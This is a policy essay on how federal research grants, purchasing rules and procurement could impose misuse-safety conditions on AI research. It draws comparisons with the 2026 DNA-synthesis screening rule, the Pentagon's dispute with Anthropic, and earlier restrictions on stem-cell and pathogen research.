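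No single agency controls that money. NSF paid for 23% of university computing research and the Defense Department for 29%, according to NCSES's *Federally financed higher education R&D expenditures*. The Department of Energy paid for only 2%, or $77 million. But it committed about $1.73 billion to computing research in fiscal year 2025, according to NCSES's *Preliminary federal obligations for research, by agency and field of R&D*. The two figures cover different years and measure slightly different things, but most of the department's computing money clearly goes outside universities, presumably to its national laboratories. A condition in its laboratory contracts would therefore cover much more work than one in its university grants.

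These figures include computer science unrelated to AI and leave out AI research in engineering and medical departments. They are still accurate enough to show that the funders could set terms for most university AI research if they acted together.

Grant conditions would leave out most of the best-known models. Industry produced over 90% of notable AI models in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). A model can count as notable because it was technically advanced, widely cited or widely used. The computing power used for such models has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, so a federal budget that grows by 7% can fund a smaller share of frontier AI work each year.

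But the most dangerous models are not necessarily the biggest. The graduate student's virus model needs a few days of training, and universities and nonprofits do much of the work on biological models. The nonprofit Arc Institute built the genome model Evo 2 with university researchers and the chipmaker Nvidia. A funder might have real influence over a project like Evo 2 but almost none over the next large language model.

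A simple formula puts these considerations together. Let *g* be the share of risky work that grantees do, *s* the share of their risky work that a condition stops, and *m* the share of the stopped work that moves to people who are not bound by it. The condition then reduces all risky work by

g × s × (1 − m).

Suppose grantees do 10% of the risky work on language models, a grant condition stops 40% of what they do, and half of the stopped work moves to a company. The total amount of risky work on language models then falls by 2%. If grantees did 50% of the risky work on biological models and the other figures stayed the same, the total for biological models would fall by 10%. Nobody has measured these quantities for AI, and the calculation treats all risky projects as equally dangerous. Still, it suggests that a funder should start with fields where universities do much of the work and researchers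 can't easily take it elsewhere.

The funders' leverage could also shrink, because they can attach conditions only to grants they award. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) asks for $3.96 billion in discretionary funding, less than half of the $8.75 billion that Congress approved for 2026, though it sets aside $655 million for AI. Congress refused a similar cut the year before, but NSF has also been slow to spend the money it has. *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds* (Quinn, 2026) reported that the agency was more than a billion dollars behind on its grants shortly before the fiscal year ended in September.

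Universities may struggle to replace federal money. Harvard's federal research revenue fell by nearly 20% in fiscal year 2026, to $506 million, according to *Harvard's Federal Research Revenue Fell 20 Percent in Fiscal Year 2026* (Nidever, 2026), a repost of a Harvard Crimson article. Its research support from other sponsors also fell, from $345 million to $333 million. Harvard was in a political fight with the government, and one year is a short time to find new sponsors. Still, if a university with Harvard's connections could not replace the lost money, most others would probably accept a fairly burdensome condition rather than give up their grants.

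### The DNA-synthesis purchasing rule

On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a national biosecurity policy on screening orders for custom DNA, which is a useful test of how far a funding condition can reach. Biologists often order DNA from companies that make it to a specified sequence, and some laboratories own benchtop synthesizers, machines that make it on the spot. Governments worry that someone could use either route to obtain part of a dangerous virus.

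Anyone who receives federal life sciences funding, directly or through another grantee, will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers from approved suppliers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes the requirements in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* To qualify, a supplier must check who its customers are, screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units that make up DNA) with an approved system, report suspicious orders, and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must block any job that an approved system has not cleared, with limited exceptions for offline use.

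ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* records that in April 2024 the government had already required researchers with federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic nucleic acids from suppliers that screen orders. That version relied mainly on suppliers' own statements that they followed the rules. Now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening systems, and the health department will publish the list of approved suppliers, according to *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide from the research training company CITI Program. The requirements take effect in stages, with all of them in force in October 2027.

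The penalties closely resemble those in the July biology policy, including possible False Claims Act cases and up to five years of ineligibility.

This rule is much easier to follow than a general duty to assess misuse. A microbiologist only has to check whether a supplier is on a list, and an auditor can compare the list with the laboratory's invoices. The people who run the screening systems make the hard judgments about which sequences are dangerous. An AI funder could copy this by requiring grantees to train large models only with computing providers that verify their customers and keep logs. An auditor could easily check the official purchases but would still have to worry about work done on other computers.

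Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from anyone. Under the policy, agencies should encourage screening of all orders, but NTI points out that nothing in the policy enforces this. Suppliers with both grant-funded and private customers may decide to screen everyone. A supplier that sells only to private buyers has little reason to bear the cost of screening, and a person planning an attack could look for such a supplier.

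Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, hopes the rule will lead companies to screen all their customers. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese-language account of reporting by *Science*, relays his concerns that some key terms are vague and that buyers might evade the rule by splitting up their orders. Gigi Gronvall, who also criticized the July policy, notes that the rule applies only in the United States and leaves many older benchtop machines in use. Drew Endy of Stanford considers the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubts that NIST will have enough money to do its part in time.

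Whether Esvelt's hope comes true depends largely on how much of a supplier's business comes from grantees. University scientists are important customers for DNA companies, and a company may find it cheaper to screen every order than to run two systems. Cloud companies depend on them much less. Amazon's cloud division reported sales of about $108 billion in 2024. American universities spent less than 4% of that amount on all computing research that fiscal year, including salaries. A cloud company could offer grantees a special service with the required logs and change nothing for its other customers.

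### Ways to reach further

Funders have several ways to extend a condition beyond the projects they pay for. The simplest is to place duties on the whole institution. The July biology policy does this by requiring universities to oversee research that others fund. A similar AI rule would extend the federal government's reach from 66% of university computing research to nearly all of it, adding about $1.4 billion of research a year. It would cover a model that a company paid a university laboratory to train, but the company could avoid the rule by training the model itself. Federal officials recognize the same limit in biology. Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) reports that an interagency group will consider further regulation or legislation, including for privately funded studies.

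Funding agencies can also set conditions on access to public computing. The Department of Energy runs some of the world's largest supercomputers, and NSF started a pilot program in 2024 that gives academics access to computing power, some of it donated by companies. The operator of a shared computer can verify users, keep logs and require tests before a team takes a model off the system. These terms can apply even to people who have no research grant. They would matter most to university teams that want to train large models but can't afford to buy the computing time, and would have little effect on a graduate student who can rent what he needs with a credit card.

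Funders could also set terms for the data they pay to create. NSF plans to support "extremely large AI-ready data sets" for other researchers, and companies will presumably want to use them too. If a model could learn something dangerous from a data set, NSF could require users to work with it in a secure environment. Bloomfield and colleagues point to OpenSAFELY, an English system that already handles health records this way, though they acknowledge that such systems have not yet handled large AI training runs. They also argue that controlling the most dangerous data would make it safer to release models openly, because outsiders would have less of it to retrain them on. Such terms could reach a company that would never apply for a grant, as long as it could not get equivalent data elsewhere.

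The Genesis Mission combines several of these possibilities. President Trump created it in November 2025 to bring together the Department of Energy's supercomputers, scientific data and laboratories for AI research. The following month, the department announced agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia. The companies want access to scientists and decades of experimental results that they can't simply buy. The department could make that access conditional on testing any resulting model for misuse before release.

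The president's order already directs the department to vet outside partners and set security standards for them. Like most research-security rules, those terms mainly concern who gets access, and a misuse test would be new. The department's bargaining position is weaker than it looks because it wants the companies' chips and models as much as they want its data. A company could refuse demanding terms, and even one that accepted them could still train other models with its own data and computers.

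Procurement reaches companies more directly than grant conditions do. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. An order the same month told agencies to require political neutrality in the language models they buy, so the government already uses contracts to influence how models behave. It could also refuse to buy a model unless the company had tested it for misuse and secured its weights. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) recommends using federal purchasing requirements to spread DNA synthesis screening, and suggests that rules for access to the American market could lead foreign suppliers to adopt it too. AI companies also want access to that market, but a rule for everyone who sells there would need a law, while the government can set terms for its own purchases now.

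### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The government can also use its buying power against limits on AI. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products might endanger national security.

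Anthropic sued, and two courts reached different conclusions. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On September 25, a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold a second designation, made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

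This case counts against the military veto that Sahoo and colleagues propose. A supplier tried to limit military use of its own technology, and the country's largest buyer of military technology punished it for trying. The Pentagon also had similar contracts with three other companies. A university that reserved the right to refuse military licenses could meet the same response from DARPA, and would have less money for lawyers than the supplier.

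The dispute is less relevant to a condition aimed at criminals and hostile governments, because the Pentagon has no obvious reason to oppose a test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons. But a company or university that accepts public money on the understanding that the funder wants caution may find that the next administration wants something else.

### The recipient's choice

A university or company will normally accept a condition if the grant is worth more to it than the cost of compliance plus the value of the work it would have to give up. If it could replace part of the money from another source, the grant is worth only the part it could not replace.

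Suppose NSF offers a university laboratory $1 million on the condition that a committee review all the laboratory's risky models before release. The laboratory could raise $300,000 from a foundation if it turned NSF down, so accepting the grant is worth $700,000 more than turning it down. Staff time and outside testing would cost $60,000, and the laboratory would lose a $150,000 project because the company paying for it refuses the review. The university accepts because these costs total $210,000, which is less than the $700,000 it gains.

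Now suppose NSF makes the same offer to a company that would otherwise pay for the research itself. The grant is worth the full $1 million to the company, but it has no review committee, so compliance costs $200,000. Reviewing all its risky models would also delay a product by a month, costing it $5 million in profit, so the company declines. If the condition covered only the funded project, and that project had nothing to do with the product, the company would accept.

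| Recipient and condition | Worth of the grant | Compliance | Work forgone or delayed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University, all of the laboratory's risky models | $700,000 | $60,000 | $150,000 | Accept |
| Company, all of its risky models | $1 million | $200,000 | $5 million | Decline |
| Company, funded project only | $1 million | $200,000 | None | Accept |

These numbers are invented, but the pattern is likely to hold widely. Funders can impose broad conditions on universities, which have few substitutes for federal money, and narrow ones on companies. For the company in this example to accept the broad condition, NSF would have to offer more than $5.2 million, mostly to compensate for the delay.

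Small institutions may also turn down grants. If a committee and outside testing cost $60,000 whatever the size of the grant, they would use 6% of a $1 million award and 60% of a $100,000 one. A condition could therefore push AI research toward large universities that already have compliance offices. NSF could reduce this effect by paying for the reviews or letting several colleges share a committee.

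Even if the university accepts the review, a professor who dislikes it can leave for a company that pays more and has more computing power. The university would still have its grant and review committee, but the work would continue where NSF couldn't see it.

### How scientists responded to earlier rules

The best evidence on displacement comes from stem cell research. On August 9, 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still create and study new lines with other money. In *Growing Stem Cells* (2012), Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern compared how often American and foreign scientists published work that built on important stem cell papers with how often they published work that built on breakthroughs in other areas. They used this comparison to estimate what American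 scientists would have published without the policy.

American output fell 35% to 40% below that level. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, and researchers at elite American universities and those with foreign collaborators then led a partial recovery. The restriction had a large effect even though it banned nothing, but scientists with the best alternatives found ways around it.

Researchers responded differently to rules on dangerous pathogens. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, Congress required background checks, registration and tighter security for laboratories that held certain microbes. *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on select agent research in the United States* (2010), by M. Beatrice Dias and colleagues, found that the number of papers and authors in anthrax and Ebola research grew after 2002, although the team had expected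 to find that scientists had left the field. Authors did come and go more quickly than in research on a bacterium that the rules did not cover.

However, the research became roughly two to five times as expensive, judging by the number of papers published per million dollars of funding. The security rules can't explain all of this increase, because the government was also spending heavily on biodefense, and new laboratories take years to produce results. The growth in papers is encouraging for funders, since it suggests that scientists will accept burdensome rules if enough money comes with them.

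In October 2014, the government temporarily stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous to mammals. It asked laboratories with other sponsors to pause voluntarily. NIH initially halted 21 projects and later let ten of them continue, including work on MERS that scientists needed to test treatments. The pause lasted until December 2017. Nobody seems to have measured how many of the affected scientists changed subjects, found other money or moved abroad, so the pause is little help in judging how far such restrictions displace research. It does show that a broad restriction can block useful work and that a funder needs a quick way to exempt it.

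Researchers already spend much of their time on compliance without a misuse review. In 2018 the Federal Demonstration Partnership, a group of federal agencies and universities, surveyed more than 11,000 lead researchers. On average, they reported spending about 44% of their research time on federally funded projects meeting requirements rather than doing research, compared with 42% in surveys from 2005 and 2012. These are researchers' own estimates, and they include writing proposals and progress reports, which people often count as part of a scientist's job. Even so, meeting an AI condition would reduce the time left for research. If a researcher has 1,000 hours a year for federal projects and spends 440 on requirements, a 20-hour review would take almost 4% of the remaining 560.

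Of these cases, the stem-cell policy is the most relevant to AI grants because it restricted federal funding but not private research. However, it barred funding for certain work, while a misuse review would only delay most projects or require safeguards. AI researchers would have less reason to leave if the review was reasonably quick.

AI researchers who wanted to leave grant-funded work could do so much more easily than anthrax researchers, who need a secure laboratory and have few possible employers. They can rent computers from almost anywhere, and companies compete to hire people with their skills. Work stopped by grant conditions is therefore probably more likely to move elsewhere in AI than it was in stem cell research, especially when the researcher is well known. Such a move is not always bad for safety, since a large company may protect its model weights better than a university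 does, but the funder would no longer know how safely the work was being done.

The pathogen study is less applicable to AI grants because the rules it examined were laws that applied to everyone who held the microbes, so scientists could not escape them by changing sponsors within the country. Its lesson about money still applies, since a funder that adds a review and also pays for testing, computing and staff gives researchers a reason to stay.

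### Influence beyond grantees

A condition can matter even if it covers a small share of current work, because universities train the people whom companies hire. According to the 2024 edition of the Stanford AI Index, about 71% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went into industry in 2022. A student who has to test models before releasing them throughout a five-year degree may keep doing so at a company, or at least know how. This is plausible but hard to verify. She could easily drop the habit under company deadlines, and students who only fill in a form every year may learn little about testing.

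There is better evidence that conditions can lead to broader law. In 1976, NIH issued safety guidelines for its grantees' experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. The following year, Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed an ordinance that made the guidelines binding on all such research in the city, including work by companies. Other companies followed the guidelines voluntarily. Ethics boards spread similarly. They began as a grant requirement, and the Food and Drug Administration later required them for clinical trials of new drugs, whoever paid for the trials. Existing public worry about both kinds of research also helped bring about these laws, and the grant conditions gave lawmakers working rules to copy.

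DNA screening may be going the same way, although it began with companies. Scientists built a poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002, and by the middle of that decade firms had developed screening software for voluntary use (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*). The federal government then moved from voluntary guidance to funding conditions. In June 2026, scientists, technologists and former White House officials asked for a legal requirement in an open letter, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (GEN, 2026). Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, have introduced a bill that would require every provider selling to American customers to screen its orders, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*.

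NTI reports that major American DNA companies support legislation to require screening across the whole market, and they have a commercial reason to, because firms that pay for screening now compete with firms that don't. A funding condition could create similar support for AI legislation if it covered enough suppliers. Universities and cloud companies that had already paid for testing and logging might want their competitors to do the same. But grantees are a small part of the AI market, so the companies that matter most could avoid these costs and oppose a law that would impose them.

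A condition might also delay legislation by making the problem look solved. Members of Congress could point to the new DNA policy as proof that the government has acted, even though it doesn't cover private buyers. NTI wants Congress to merge the House and Senate bills and pass the combined bill early in the session that begins in January 2027. If Congress does so, AI funders will have a recent example of a condition that helped produce a general rule. If the bills stall while the purchasing rule takes effect, it will seem more likely that the condition took the place of a general rule.
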